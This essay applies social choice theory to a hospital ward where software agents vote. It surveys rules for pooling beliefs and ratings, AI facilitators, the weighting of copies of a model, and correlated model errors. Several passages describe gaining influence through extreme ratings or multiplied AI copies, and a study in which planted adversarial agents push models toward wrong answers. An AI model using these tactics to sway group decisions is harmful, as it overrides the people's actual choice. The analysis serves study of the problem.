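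Mongin and the 2013 paper disagree about how far this criticism extends. Mongin thought that unanimity could be spurious even without uncertainty. In a second version of his bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect, the other wants only the second, and each accepts the unwanted effect for the sake of the wanted one. He held that their agreement has no force either. The 2013 paper treats differences in taste as unproblematic, because tastes cannot be wrong. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, a swap is good for both. That seems the better view of ordinary compromises, since people who support a plan for different reasons can all get what they wanted, whereas P1 and S1 cannot.

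### Pooling beliefs before utilities

The group could instead settle on a probability first and then combine the utilities. Gilboa and colleagues cite Howard Raiffa, who noted in 1968 that the experts on a panel may all prefer one option while their average probabilities and average utilities favour another. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide. They clearly are for the bed plan, but averaging can fail badly when members have private information.

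Mongin shows this with an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then estimate the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, which means zero or two. Someone who drew black will answer 0.9, because the other person probably drew black too. Someone who drew white will answer 0.1. If both answer 0.1, the average is also 0.1, but an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

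If the two people heard each other's answers, each would draw the same conclusion and change their estimate to 1. A ward could therefore reduce the danger by having members share their estimates, and preferably the evidence behind them, before anyone pools the numbers. An observer may also have reason to distrust the whole panel. In *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), the experts agree on an option's value although their underlying beliefs differ widely, and a decision maker who doubts their expertise chooses a safe alternative.

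In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) point out a second fault in averaging. The result depends on whether the group averages before or after it learns something new. Suppose P1 and S1 put the probability of a busy night at 0.9 and 0.1, then receive an ambulance report that is nine times as likely before a busy night as before a quiet one. If they average first, they get 0.5, which the report raises to 0.9. If they update first, P1 moves to about 0.99 and S1 to 0.5, and the average is about 0.74. A plan that requires a probability of 0.8 would therefore pass if they average first but fail if they update first.

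A geometric average avoids this. For two equally weighted members and two states, the group converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds and takes the square root. P1's odds are 9 to 1 and S1's are 1 to 9, so the group starts at even odds and reaches 0.9 after the report in either order. But it still fails in the urn example, because averaging two answers of 0.1 gives 0.1 again. It also gives extreme estimates great influence. If S1 reports a probability of zero, the group's probability is zero whatever P1 has seen.

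Pivato and Tchouante conclude that no one theorem should settle both what a group believes and how it weighs people's interests, because the first is a question about evidence and the second is an ethical one. For the ethical question, they apply the Pareto principle only to prospects that depend on events whose probabilities even people with very different beliefs nearly agree on. For example, P1 and S1 might disagree about tomorrow's temperature but both give a probability of about one half to its tenth decimal digit being even. They derive Harsanyi's weighted sum from agreement on such prospects, which leaves the group free to form its beliefs in some other way.

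Members could also report a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose P1 thinks the probability of a busy night could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and supports a plan only if it has an expected gain across that whole range. P1 would then stop supporting the bed plan, which has an expected loss at 0.4. More generally, if the members' ranges overlap, any plan they all support passes the 2013 test, because at any probability in the overlap they all expect to do at least as well with the plan as without it.

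Members who hold ranges of probabilities will often be unable to compare two options. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, considered whether a group should refrain from judging X to be at least as good as Y when no member judges it so. In their example, Ann and Bob both give state A a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives both of them 0. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, because Ann would expect to gain from the reform if the probability of A were 0.8, and Bob if it were 0.2. Under this principle, the group could not say so either. Yet the reform loses 40 points in total in either state, and this time Ann and Bob have the same beliefs.

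## The total, the worst-off member and who picks the rule

The complaint that the reform loses 40 points depends on adding Ann's points to Bob's. A total is only one way to combine ratings, and another rule can reverse a decision even when everyone agrees about what will happen. Suppose three members rate two options from 0 to 10:

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Sum | Lowest | Product |
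|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 162 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 216 |

The additive rule picks the option with the highest sum of ratings, which is X. The least-misery rule picks the option whose lowest rating is highest, which is Y. Choosing X over Y gives members 1 and 2 three more points each and member 3 four fewer. We can't tell from the ratings whether that is fair, so whoever chooses the rule makes an ethical choice.

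The additive rule is utilitarianism applied to ratings. Least misery resembles Rawls's difference principle, although Rawls was concerned with the worst-off people's share of basic goods, not their ratings. The term "least misery" comes from research on software that recommends films or restaurants to groups. In *Group modeling*, Masthoff (2004) studied how people choose television programmes for a group when they know each viewer's preferences. Participants used least misery and averages, which rank options in the same order as sums. They also used "average without misery", which drops any option that someone rates below a threshold and averages the ratings of the rest. With a threshold of 3, X drops out and Y wins, but with a threshold of 2, X stays in and wins. The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) found no clear conclusion in this literature about which rule suits which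 application.

### How each rule can go wrong

The additive rule can favor an option that gives many members small gains and one member a large loss. If ten members each gain one point and an eleventh falls from 9 points to 0, the total rises by one.

Least misery has the opposite fault, because only the lowest rating counts. Suppose member 3 rates X at 5 instead of 2. Y's lowest rating is 6, so it still wins, even though it is only one point better for member 3 and three points worse for each of the others. Adding a thousand members who agreed with members 1 and 2 would not change the result. Any member can also come close to vetoing an option by rating it 0. Ratings of 2, 9 and 9 tie with 2, 2 and 2. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest ratings, then the third-lowest, and so on.

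Least misery can also violate the Pareto principle when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two members can have 4 points each for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each expects 5 points from the toss, so both prefer it. If the group applies least misery to the final outcomes, it rejects the toss, because one member will end up with 0. The members agree on the probabilities, so their unanimity isn't spurious in Mongin's sense.

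A common compromise is to multiply the ratings, which economists call the Nash social welfare function. Under multiplication, a rise from 2 to 3 counts as much as a rise from 6 to 9, so low ratings get extra weight but not absolute priority. In the table, Y has the higher product. If member 3 rated X at 3, X would win by 243 to 216, while least misery would still pick Y. The rule's weakness is that a single rating of 0 makes the whole product 0, so ratings of 10, 10 and 0 lose to 1, 1 and 1.

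The ward's rankings fit many different ratings. Here is one set, with a column for the patient whom option A would discharge early:

| Option | P1, S1 and S2 (each) | P2 and P3 (each) | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: early discharge | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| B: move to another ward | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| C: postpone an operation | 5 | 4 | 5 |

If only the five members count, A wins under all three rules, with a total of 39 and a lowest rating of 6. If the patient counts too, A still wins under the sum and the product, with a total of 40 against 34 for B and 28 for C. Under least misery, however, C wins because its lowest rating is 4, compared with 3 for B and 1 for A, so the ward postpones the operation. The patient waiting for that operation has not rated the options yet. If that patient rated C at 2 and the other options at 8, B would win under least misery. The rule protects only the people whose ratings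 the ward collects, and the ward has to decide whose ratings to collect before it applies any rule.

### Comparing one member's points with another's

All of these calculations treat a 6 from one member as equal to a 6 from another. Comparing how well off different people are is called interpersonal comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as whether member 3 is worse off than member 1, from comparisons of units, such as whether member 3's loss is larger than member 1's gain. A third kind concerns only whether someone is above or below a meaningful zero.

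The rules need different comparisons. Suppose member 3 uses a private scale, and the group rewrites the ratings by doubling them or by adding 5. Either change leaves member 3's preference for Y over X intact:

| Member 3's ratings of X and Y | Sum (X, Y) | Lowest (X, Y) | Product (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6, as reported | 20, 18: X | 2, 6: Y | 162, 216: Y |
| 4 and 12, doubled | 22, 24: Y | 4, 6: Y | 324, 432: Y |
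| 7 and 11, raised by 5 | 25, 23: X | 7, 6: X | 567, 396: X |

Doubling one member's ratings reverses which option has the higher sum, so the sum needs ratings in a common unit. Least misery needs comparable rating levels, because adding 5 to one member's ratings reverses its choice. Changing a member's unit never changes which option has the higher product, because doubling that member's ratings doubles the product for both options, but the result does depend on where each member's zero lies.

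Even perfect comparisons between members would not settle which rule to use. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if both levels and units are comparable, a few further conditions leave only leximin and rules that agree with the sum except possibly in ties. One condition is that the person who will be best off anyway must not always get their way. The product is not among the remaining rules because its result can change when everybody's ratings rise by the same amount. If all six ratings in the first table rose by 10, X would win instead, by 4,332 to 4,096.

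*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes a machine that maximises people's average rating of possible futures. It concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's ratings, but adds them anyway because a powerful machine that served only one person's values would make that person a dictator. It also limits every rating to between 0 and 1.

Such a limit stops anyone from answering "a million", but it doesn't make people's answers comparable, as *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) notes. A stricter version rescales each member's ratings so that their best option gets 10 and their worst gets 0. With only X and Y, members 1 and 2 would give 10 to X and 0 to Y, and member 3 would do the reverse. Adding the ratings would then give the same result as a majority vote, with no information about who cares more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds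 that scales anchored to people's best and worst outcomes run into problems with expensive tastes and with the adapted desires that Sen described.

A better foundation would be something outside the members that they all value in the same way. Caradonna and Raines (2026) define one in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. In the ward, suppose that one extra hour of nursing raised every member's rating by one point, whatever the plan. A three-point difference would then correspond to three nursing hours for every member. The general definition replaces nursing hours with any change to the outcome that raises every member's utility by the same amount. Caradonna and Raines prove that a group that relies on such a common unit and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions must add up its members' utilities.

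However, the same preferences can fit several units. For members who maximise expected utility, Harsanyi's sum, the sum of stretched ratings and the product are all totals measured in different units. Choosing a unit can therefore amount to choosing a rule, and Caradonna and Raines accept that the choice needs further economic or normative reasons. They also don't claim that the units measure what anyone feels. An extra nursing hour might matter far more to an exhausted nurse than to a rested one, but the common unit would count it equally for both.

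### A software member's rating

People have similar bodies and needs, which is why Sen could compare Nero with the other Romans fairly confidently. With software, there is much less basis for comparison. Many AI agents learn by maximising a numerical reward that their designers define. If a designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, the agent's best course of action stays the same, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the scale. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) has this problem even when comparing software with software, because its measure of the distance between two systems can fail to match them when they differ only in the scale of their rewards.

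*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes another mismatch between people and machines. An AI agent can report exactly how much reward it has accumulated, while people struggle to quantify theirs. Two AI agents can be compared on the same reward, but a reward means something different to an agent than to a person. S1 and S2 share a scale because they are copies of one model, but that doesn't make their scale comparable to P1's.

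A designer could use this freedom to give a software member extra influence. Suppose P1, P2 and P3 each rate the first plan 7 and the second 5, while S1, which reports only 0 or 10, rates the first 0 and the second 10. The second plan wins by 25 points to 21, although three of the four members prefer the first and every rating is within the permitted scale. Least misery also picks the second plan, because its lowest rating is 5 and the first plan's is 0.

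It is also doubtful that the 0 records any misery. If S1 has no well-being, giving priority to its 0 protects nobody. The rating might still be informative, for example if it reflects a forecast that the first plan will harm a patient. In that case, the ward should treat it as evidence about the patient and ask what it is based on.

### When nobody names a rule

People increasingly ask language models for one recommendation that suits several people, and they seldom specify how to combine their preferences. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested what GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus do when no rule is specified. Each task gave two users' ratings of five options. Half of the 2,000 sets of ratings were synthetic, and half came from film ratings on the MovieLens website. In 1,200 of the sets, the additive rule and least misery produced different winners.

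In one of these, "you" rated option C at 1 and option D at 4, and the "other" user rated C at 9 and D at 4. C had the higher total, 10 against 8, but D had the higher minimum, 4 against 1. When the user let the models choose a method, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D.

Du gave each model every set of ratings under three instructions. The first asked only for a joint recommendation. The second let the model choose a reasonable way to combine the preferences and asked for a brief explanation. The third told the model not to decide the trade-off itself and to consult the user if reasonable approaches would lead to different choices.

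With no instruction about the method, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of the conflicting cases. They generally didn't present the choice of rule as a separate decision or ask about it first. This table gives the share of recommendations that matched the additive winner:

| Model | Synthetic, method unspecified | Synthetic, model chooses | Films, method unspecified | Films, model chooses |
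|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other recommendations matched the least-misery winner. All three models applied both rules correctly in all 1,500 trials when told which to use, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the differences. A settled policy doesn't seem to explain them either, because when Du repeated an identical prompt, GPT changed its choice in 8% of cases, Qwen in 10% and Claude in 20%. A match also doesn't prove that the model followed that rule, because it may have reached the same option another way.

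The third instruction changed the models' behaviour almost completely. Claude and Qwen never made a recommendation in the conflicting cases, and GPT did so once in 1,200. Instead, they explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. When both users had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases, so they weren't refusing to answer in general. When the favourites differed but the two rules agreed on a winner, Claude made a recommendation in 65% of cases, Qwen in 20% and GPT in 1%. Caution is defensible in those cases, since a third rule might pick a different option.

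One extra sentence in the prompt is therefore enough to make the choice of rule visible, at least in one-off tasks with two users and explicit numbers. Du's scoring also treats the two users' ratings as comparable, a considerable assumption for star ratings that people gave separately. The person the model consults is one of the two users and so has a stake in which rule is chosen. In the example, "you" would get 4 points under least misery and only 1 under the additive rule.

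Voting on the rule has the same weakness. In the choice between X and Y, members 1 and 2 do better under the additive rule and could outvote member 3, so X would win. A group is more likely to choose fairly if it settles the rule before anyone knows the ratings. A member who could be any of the three would then expect an average of 6.7 points from X or a guaranteed 6 from Y, and could reasonably prefer either. If the ward instead asks S1 to combine the ratings without naming a rule, S1 chooses the rule as well as voting.

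### AI facilitators and members who lose

AI can also affect a decision before the vote, by moderating the discussion. Most experiments on this use a "hidden profile" task, in which each member has only some of the facts and the best option becomes clear only when they combine them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 1,475 participants in 281 groups, who had to choose a host city for a sports event. Groups with an AI facilitator based on GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 possible facts than groups without one. All five members contributed a new fact in 61% of the facilitated groups, compared with 39% of the others. Yet only 23% of the facilitated groups chose the best city, against 31% of the unassisted groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding up the favourable and unfavourable facts they had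 mentioned would have led 63% of the facilitated groups and 60% of the unassisted groups to the best city. Much of the problem therefore lay in how groups used the facts they had shared.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with 138 groups of three choosing a job candidate. Their facilitator, based on GPT-5, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. It wasn't told which candidate was best. The share of groups that unanimously chose the right one rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The model, the group size and the task all differed from the earlier experiment, so it isn't clear which of these explains the better result. Groups with a facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously,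 which may account for some of the gain because only a unanimous vote counted as correct.

In the many group decisions that have no correct answer, a facilitator may push the group in some direction without anyone noticing. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people in groups of three divide $7,200 of real donations among charities. The LLM facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high without them. But one type of facilitator reduced the average share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points. Transcripts suggest this happened because facilitators repeated members' proposals, including unusual ones, which gave them more prominence. Participants preferred the facilitated discussions and often said they were more inclusive, although speaking turns were no more evenly distributed. The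 analysis of individual charities was exploratory, so the size of the shift needs confirmation.

Whatever the rule, some members will lose, and the group often needs their cooperation afterwards. Political scientists call their acceptance of the result "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it among 181 people voting on workplace policies such as a $30 minimum wage. An AI had interviewed other people about their views, and some participants could explore a display of those views with recordings of the experiences behind them. The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. The effect on willingness to comply was about half as large and less certain, and support for the policies barely changed.

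Every participant lost every vote, because the researchers had fixed the results in advance and selected the displayed profiles to match. The display therefore increased trust in decisions that no real vote had produced. A ward could use a similar display to help member 3 accept X, but member 3's acceptance would not show that the additive rule was the right one.

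## What changes when software casts votes

If only the three people on the ward voted, B (moving a patient to another ward) would beat A (the early discharge) by two votes to one. S1 and S2 both put A first, and their ballots turn this into a three-to-two win for A. Whether they should have that effect depends on what a software ballot expresses, and the same ranking could express at least three things:

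| What the ballot expresses | What its weight should depend on | What a second copy adds |
|---|---|---|
| The software's own interests | Whether it has interests that matter morally | A second claim, if the copy is a separate being |
| The wishes of a person it represents | That person's right to vote | Nothing, unless it represents somebody else |
| Evidence about what is true or right | How accurate it is, and how independent of the other ballots | Little or nothing |

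Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two reasons for consulting many individuals, which help to explain the table. The first is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This supports equal votes and applies to ballots that express interests, whether the software's own or those of a person it represents. The second is that large groups may reach better results, which is a reason to count a ballot as evidence. This reason doesn't particularly support equal votes, because a more accurate member should count for more. Baum points out that it also needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the vote itself. On the ward, that might be how many discharged patients return as emergencies.

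### Should software's own preferences count?

Baum uses "standing" for the question of whose views a procedure includes. His candidates include children, future generations, animals and AI systems, and he suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI arguably should have standing. He also argues that designers can't leave the question to the procedure, because somebody must first decide who votes on it. For example, women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

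The ward would have the same difficulty deciding whether software may vote. Software votes help P1, who wants A, and hurt P2 and P3, who want B. If each member supports the answer that leads to its favourite option, all five members together would approve software votes by three to two, but the three people alone would refuse them by two to one.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss software that could have conscious experiences and desires, and whose interests would therefore matter in their own right. They warn that ignoring these interests could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. One reason is that designers could create minds that gain far more well-being than people do from the same resources, or minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least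 fourteen stars exist.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that equalising influence between minds by looking only at the structure of their preferences may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. A ranking of three options also doesn't show whether S1 has any experiences, since S1 could submit the same ranking either way. If S1's designer chose what S1 prefers, counting those preferences may in practice give the designer a vote.

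Even if S1 had interests that mattered, that alone wouldn't mean it should vote. Children have interests but are excluded from elections on the ground that they can't yet make reasoned judgements, and Baum thinks this may do little harm as long as their parents have standing. The ward's patients have far more at stake than S1, but they have no vote. If the hospital was unsure about S1's moral status, it could limit how staff treat S1 without giving it a vote on which patient goes home.

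### One member, one vote, many copies

Equal votes work reasonably well among people partly because nobody can quickly create more adult voters. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a paper by Baum, mentions fertility policy and genocide as ways to bias a society's combined values by changing who belongs to it. If software can vote, someone can add voters just by copying a file and paying for the hardware to run the copies.

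Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could soon outnumber people, which would increase the collective strength of their claims. They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one mind whose claims outweigh a person's with many minds that outnumber people. The difference matters for voting because equal votes stop a single software member from outweighing a person but give its owner a reason to create more such members.

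If the people favour B over A by some margin, an equal number of copies that all prefer A can produce a tie, and one more copy wins the vote for A. On the ward the margin is one vote, so S1 alone produces a tie and S2 breaks it. Once the copies outnumber the people, the people's votes make no difference. With four copies and three people, four votes are a majority, so the copies win every vote between two options even if all three people oppose them. Under a rule that lets a minority block decisions, fewer copies would be enough to block one.

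The ward could respond by giving each model one vote, however many copies are running. S1 and S2 then share a vote, and A and B tie at two each under plurality. Under the Borda count A still wins, with 6 points against 4 for B and 2 for C, because P2 and P3 rank it second. This remedy breaks anonymity, but that seems acceptable. A harder problem is deciding what counts as one model. An owner could retrain S2 slightly, or give it different instructions, and claim it is now a separate model. The remedy can also be unfair. If S1 votes on behalf of a surgeon and S2 on behalf of a physiotherapist, merging their ballots takes a vote away from a person.

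Giving each software ballot less weight doesn't stop copies from deciding the outcome unless their total weight is capped. Suppose one person and k copies of a program vote for A, two people vote for B, and each copy's ballot has weight w. A gets 1 + kw votes and B gets 2, so A wins whenever kw is greater than 1. At half a vote each, two copies produce a tie and three make A win. At a tenth of a vote each, A needs eleven copies to win.

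A better remedy for most purposes is to attach every vote to a person, who can cast it directly or through software. If S1 and S2 both work for P1, the three of them share one vote and B wins by two to one. If S1 and S2 instead represent two absent colleagues who prefer A, A wins by three to two and the copying has done no harm. The ward has to check who each delegate represents, but hospitals and electoral offices already know how to identify people. This remedy gives no vote to software with interests of its own, if such software ever exists. It also doesn't prevent thousands of people from relying on the same model, whose mistakes would then appear on all their ballots.

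### Condorcet's jury theorem

Mistakes matter most when each vote is evidence about which option is correct. Suppose exactly one of two options is correct, and each member picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if p is above one half, a majority of an odd number of members (three or more) is more likely to be right than one member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, majorities of larger groups are less likely to be right, and the probability approaches 0.

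With five members and p = 0.8, the majority is right if at least three members are:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.942.

If five members vote independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. If the five are copies of one program that always give the same answer, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single copy.

The next table shows what happens when identical copies of a model join three people in a vote. Each voter is right 80% of the time, the people err independently of each other and of the model, and a coin toss breaks ties.

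| Copies voting beside three people | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 89.6% |
| 3 | 84.8% |
| 4 or more | 80.0% |

S1 and S2 therefore add nothing to the group's accuracy in this example, although they can change its decision. Two more independent members would have raised that accuracy from 89.6% to 94.2%.

It can still be right to give copies of a model more than one vote in total if the model is more accurate than the people. When errors are independent, both answers are equally likely beforehand and both mistakes are equally costly, the best weight for a member who is right with probability p is proportional to log(p / (1 − p)). This formula comes from multiplying the odds that each ballot contributes. A model that is right 95% of the time gets about 2.1 times the weight of a person who is right 80% of the time. If the model has two votes and three people have one each, the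 people can overrule it when they are unanimous, and the group is right 96.8% of the time. The ward would get this result by counting S1 and S2 in full, but the extra vote would be justified by the model's accuracy, so a third copy should add no weight.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using five different models instead of five copies of one might make their errors more independent. Li and Hai (2026) tested this in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models approved or rejected items in four kinds of task: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a mathematical solution is correct, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a common misconception. Each model judged every item once at a setting that minimises randomness and three times at a more random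 setting.

Their theoretical model gives each software voter a hidden score for each item,

Zᵢ = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ,

and the voter approves if its score is below a cutoff. W and εᵢ are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. W is common to all voters. It might represent a misleading sentence in a patient's notes that every model misreads. εᵢ is specific to voter i. The correlation ρ determines how much of the score the voters share, from 0 for independent voters to nearly 1 for near-copies, and it can differ between good and bad proposals.

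In a very large group the individual parts average out, but W remains. Li and Hai show that the majority's error rate then approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For any ρ above 0 this is a floor that no number of extra voters can lower. For open models from different families, they estimated an average ρ of about 0.6. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the floor is about 13.9%, compared with 20% for a single voter. Three people with the same accuracy and truly independent errors would do better, at 10.4%, although people who trained at the same hospital probably share some errors too. Correlations varied widely between pairs of models. Over the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, between 21% and 90% of a single voter's error would remain.

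Asking one model repeatedly barely helped. The median correlation between repeated samples was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Models from the same developer didn't reliably have the most similar errors either. After Li and Hai adjusted for capability and task, models from the same family were not clearly more correlated on bad items than models from different families. A ward that wants varied advice would therefore have to test its models together on past cases rather than choose them by brand.

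Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, found a similar limit when three different models used the same search results to determine how 1,189 questions from a betting market had turned out. Confidence-weighted voting was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. When the models first debated their answers, accuracy dropped to about 76%, below that of each model alone. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models persuading ones that had been right. But on the 47% of questions where the models were unanimous and confident, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota proposes settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people, so that the models' votes determine when a person reviews a question instead of outvoting that person.

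### How many approvals to require

Shared errors also affect how many approvals a group should require. Suppose three members review proposed discharges, half of which are safe. Each member approves 80% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. Accepting an unsafe discharge is five times as bad as refusing a safe one, so the loss is the share of safe discharges refused plus five times the share of unsafe ones accepted.

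| Reviewers | Approvals required | Safe ones refused | Unsafe ones accepted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 of 3 | 0.8% | 48.8% | 2.45 |
| Independent | 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 10.4% | 0.62 |
| Independent | 3 of 3 | 48.8% | 0.8% | 0.53 |
| Identical copies | Any | 20% | 20% | 1.20 |

Independent reviewers do best with a unanimity requirement. If the reviewers are copies of each other, the threshold makes no difference, and the ward would do better to refuse every discharge, for a loss of 1. Real models fall between these extremes. Li and Hai show that correlation weakens the protection unanimity gives against bad proposals. If the members' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, a unanimous yes can even be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote, because the members may all have made the same mistake.

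To test whether such calculations help in practice, Li and Hai estimated accuracies and correlations on half of the items and used them to choose thresholds for the other half. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Thresholds based on accuracy and how bad each mistake was, but treating errors as independent, reduced this to 52.50. Including the correlations reduced it further to 50.77 and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. Most of the gain came from no longer treating the two mistakes as equally bad. The items all came from four benchmarks and no people voted, so the results may not carry over to a mixed group. The benchmarks also had known answers, whereas a ward seldom learns whether a discharge it refused would have been safe.

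### Software that votes for a person

Attaching each vote to a person solves the problem of copies only if the software votes as that person would. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026), in *Generative AI voting*, compared AI votes with real ones from US national elections and from Aarau, a Swiss town where residents voted on how to spend a public budget. They gave language models a description of each voter, including demographics, political interests and, for Aarau, the kinds of projects the voter favoured, and asked the models to fill in a ballot. The study covers more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 elections.

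Agreement between the AI voters and individual human voters, measured by comparing options two at a time, averaged 84.5% in the US elections, where the ballot offered a choice between two sides. It fell to 28% in a hypothetical vote on Aarau's projects and to less than 6% in the actual vote. When the ballot format changed, for example from approving projects to distributing points among them, people's choices stayed 97% consistent, while those of four language models averaged 71% to 76%.

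The collective results were much closer to the human ones, but this depended on the rule. Under the usual method, called utilitarian greedy, the town funds the most popular project it can afford, then the next, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters, and a project wins only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

Equal shares can produce the same result even when AI delegates misread some voters. Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100, and projects X, Y and Z cost 40 each. Six voters support X and Y, four support Z, and ties go to X. The greedy method funds X and Y. Equal shares gives each voter 10, so X's six supporters have 60, which is enough for X but not for both X and Y. Z's four supporters have exactly the 40 they need, so X and Z are funded. If AI delegates misread two of the six and vote only for Z, the greedy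 method funds X and Z instead of X and Y, while equal shares still funds X and Z.

Majumdar and colleagues found the same tendency in Aarau. Equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, produced results that matched the human ones by 69.9% on average, which they report as 31.6% higher than under the greedy method. Part of the advantage came from equal shares picking more winners, but the match was still 22.8% higher when they compared equal numbers of winners. They explain that cheap projects need little support and tend to win whoever votes. In Aarau, 84% of the winners stayed the same under equal shares even when 80% of voters abstained. A rule this insensitive to missing voters will also hide bad delegates, because the town could get roughly the right projects from ballots that misrepresent nearly everyone who supposedly cast them.

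The researchers also simulated AI votes for people likely to abstain. Replacing up to three quarters of the least engaged voters restored some projects that had lost only because these people didn't vote, and it worked better than replacing voters at random. They don't recommend AI as a substitute for people who choose not to vote. They tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so current ones may predict votes better.

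An earlier experiment suggests why a delegate can go wrong even with good information. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) compared 180 Zurich students with the same number of voters simulated by GPT-4 Turbo or LLaMA-2 in a vote on 24 city projects. When voters could approve any number of projects, the students approved anywhere from two to all 24, while GPT-4 usually approved about five. When given no description of the voter, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, apparently because it stereotyped students. Descriptions brought its collective ranking closer to the students', raising the rank correlation from 0.39 to 0.54 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). But GPT-4 then followed the descriptions too closely. The students gave nearly half of their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and the simulated voters gave more. A delegate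 that knows only what a person says they like may leave out that person's concern for others.

Reversing the order of the list also changed the results, especially for LLaMA-2, whose new ranking had a correlation of −0.2 with the old one. Each simulated voter still explained its choices convincingly, and the problem showed only when Yang and colleagues added up the votes. A person who checks a delegate's reasoning one ballot at a time could therefore easily miss it.

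Delegates can also change their answers under pressure from other software. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one model make a final decision after reading the opinions of five others. The questions had known answers, and the researchers secretly instructed some of the five to argue for a wrong one. Most models coped with one or two such opponents, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A single opponent also lowered accuracy more when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. For Qwen2.5 14B, the difference was about 10 percentage points on questions about social bias that could be answered from their text.

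The experiment used fairly small or old models and no people, so it doesn't show how a current delegate would respond to a nurse. It suggests that limiting copies to one vote isn't enough if they can all join the discussion first. If S1 represents a surgeon and reads three confident messages from copies of another model, those copies may change S1's vote even if they cast none themselves. The ward could collect S1's ballot before the discussion, but S1 would then miss any facts that only the other members know.

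## Correcting preferences before they are counted

If other software can argue S1 out of a sound ballot, a hospital can also try to correct an unsound one before the count. On the ward, the hospital would change the rankings that support early discharge (A) and keep the voting rule as it is. Philosophers proposed correcting people's preferences this way decades before computer scientists wrote procedures for it.

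### Preferences that philosophers would exclude

In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his weighted sum of utilities. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill gives nobody a reason to help one person hurt another. A sadist's preferences about food or rest would still count in full.

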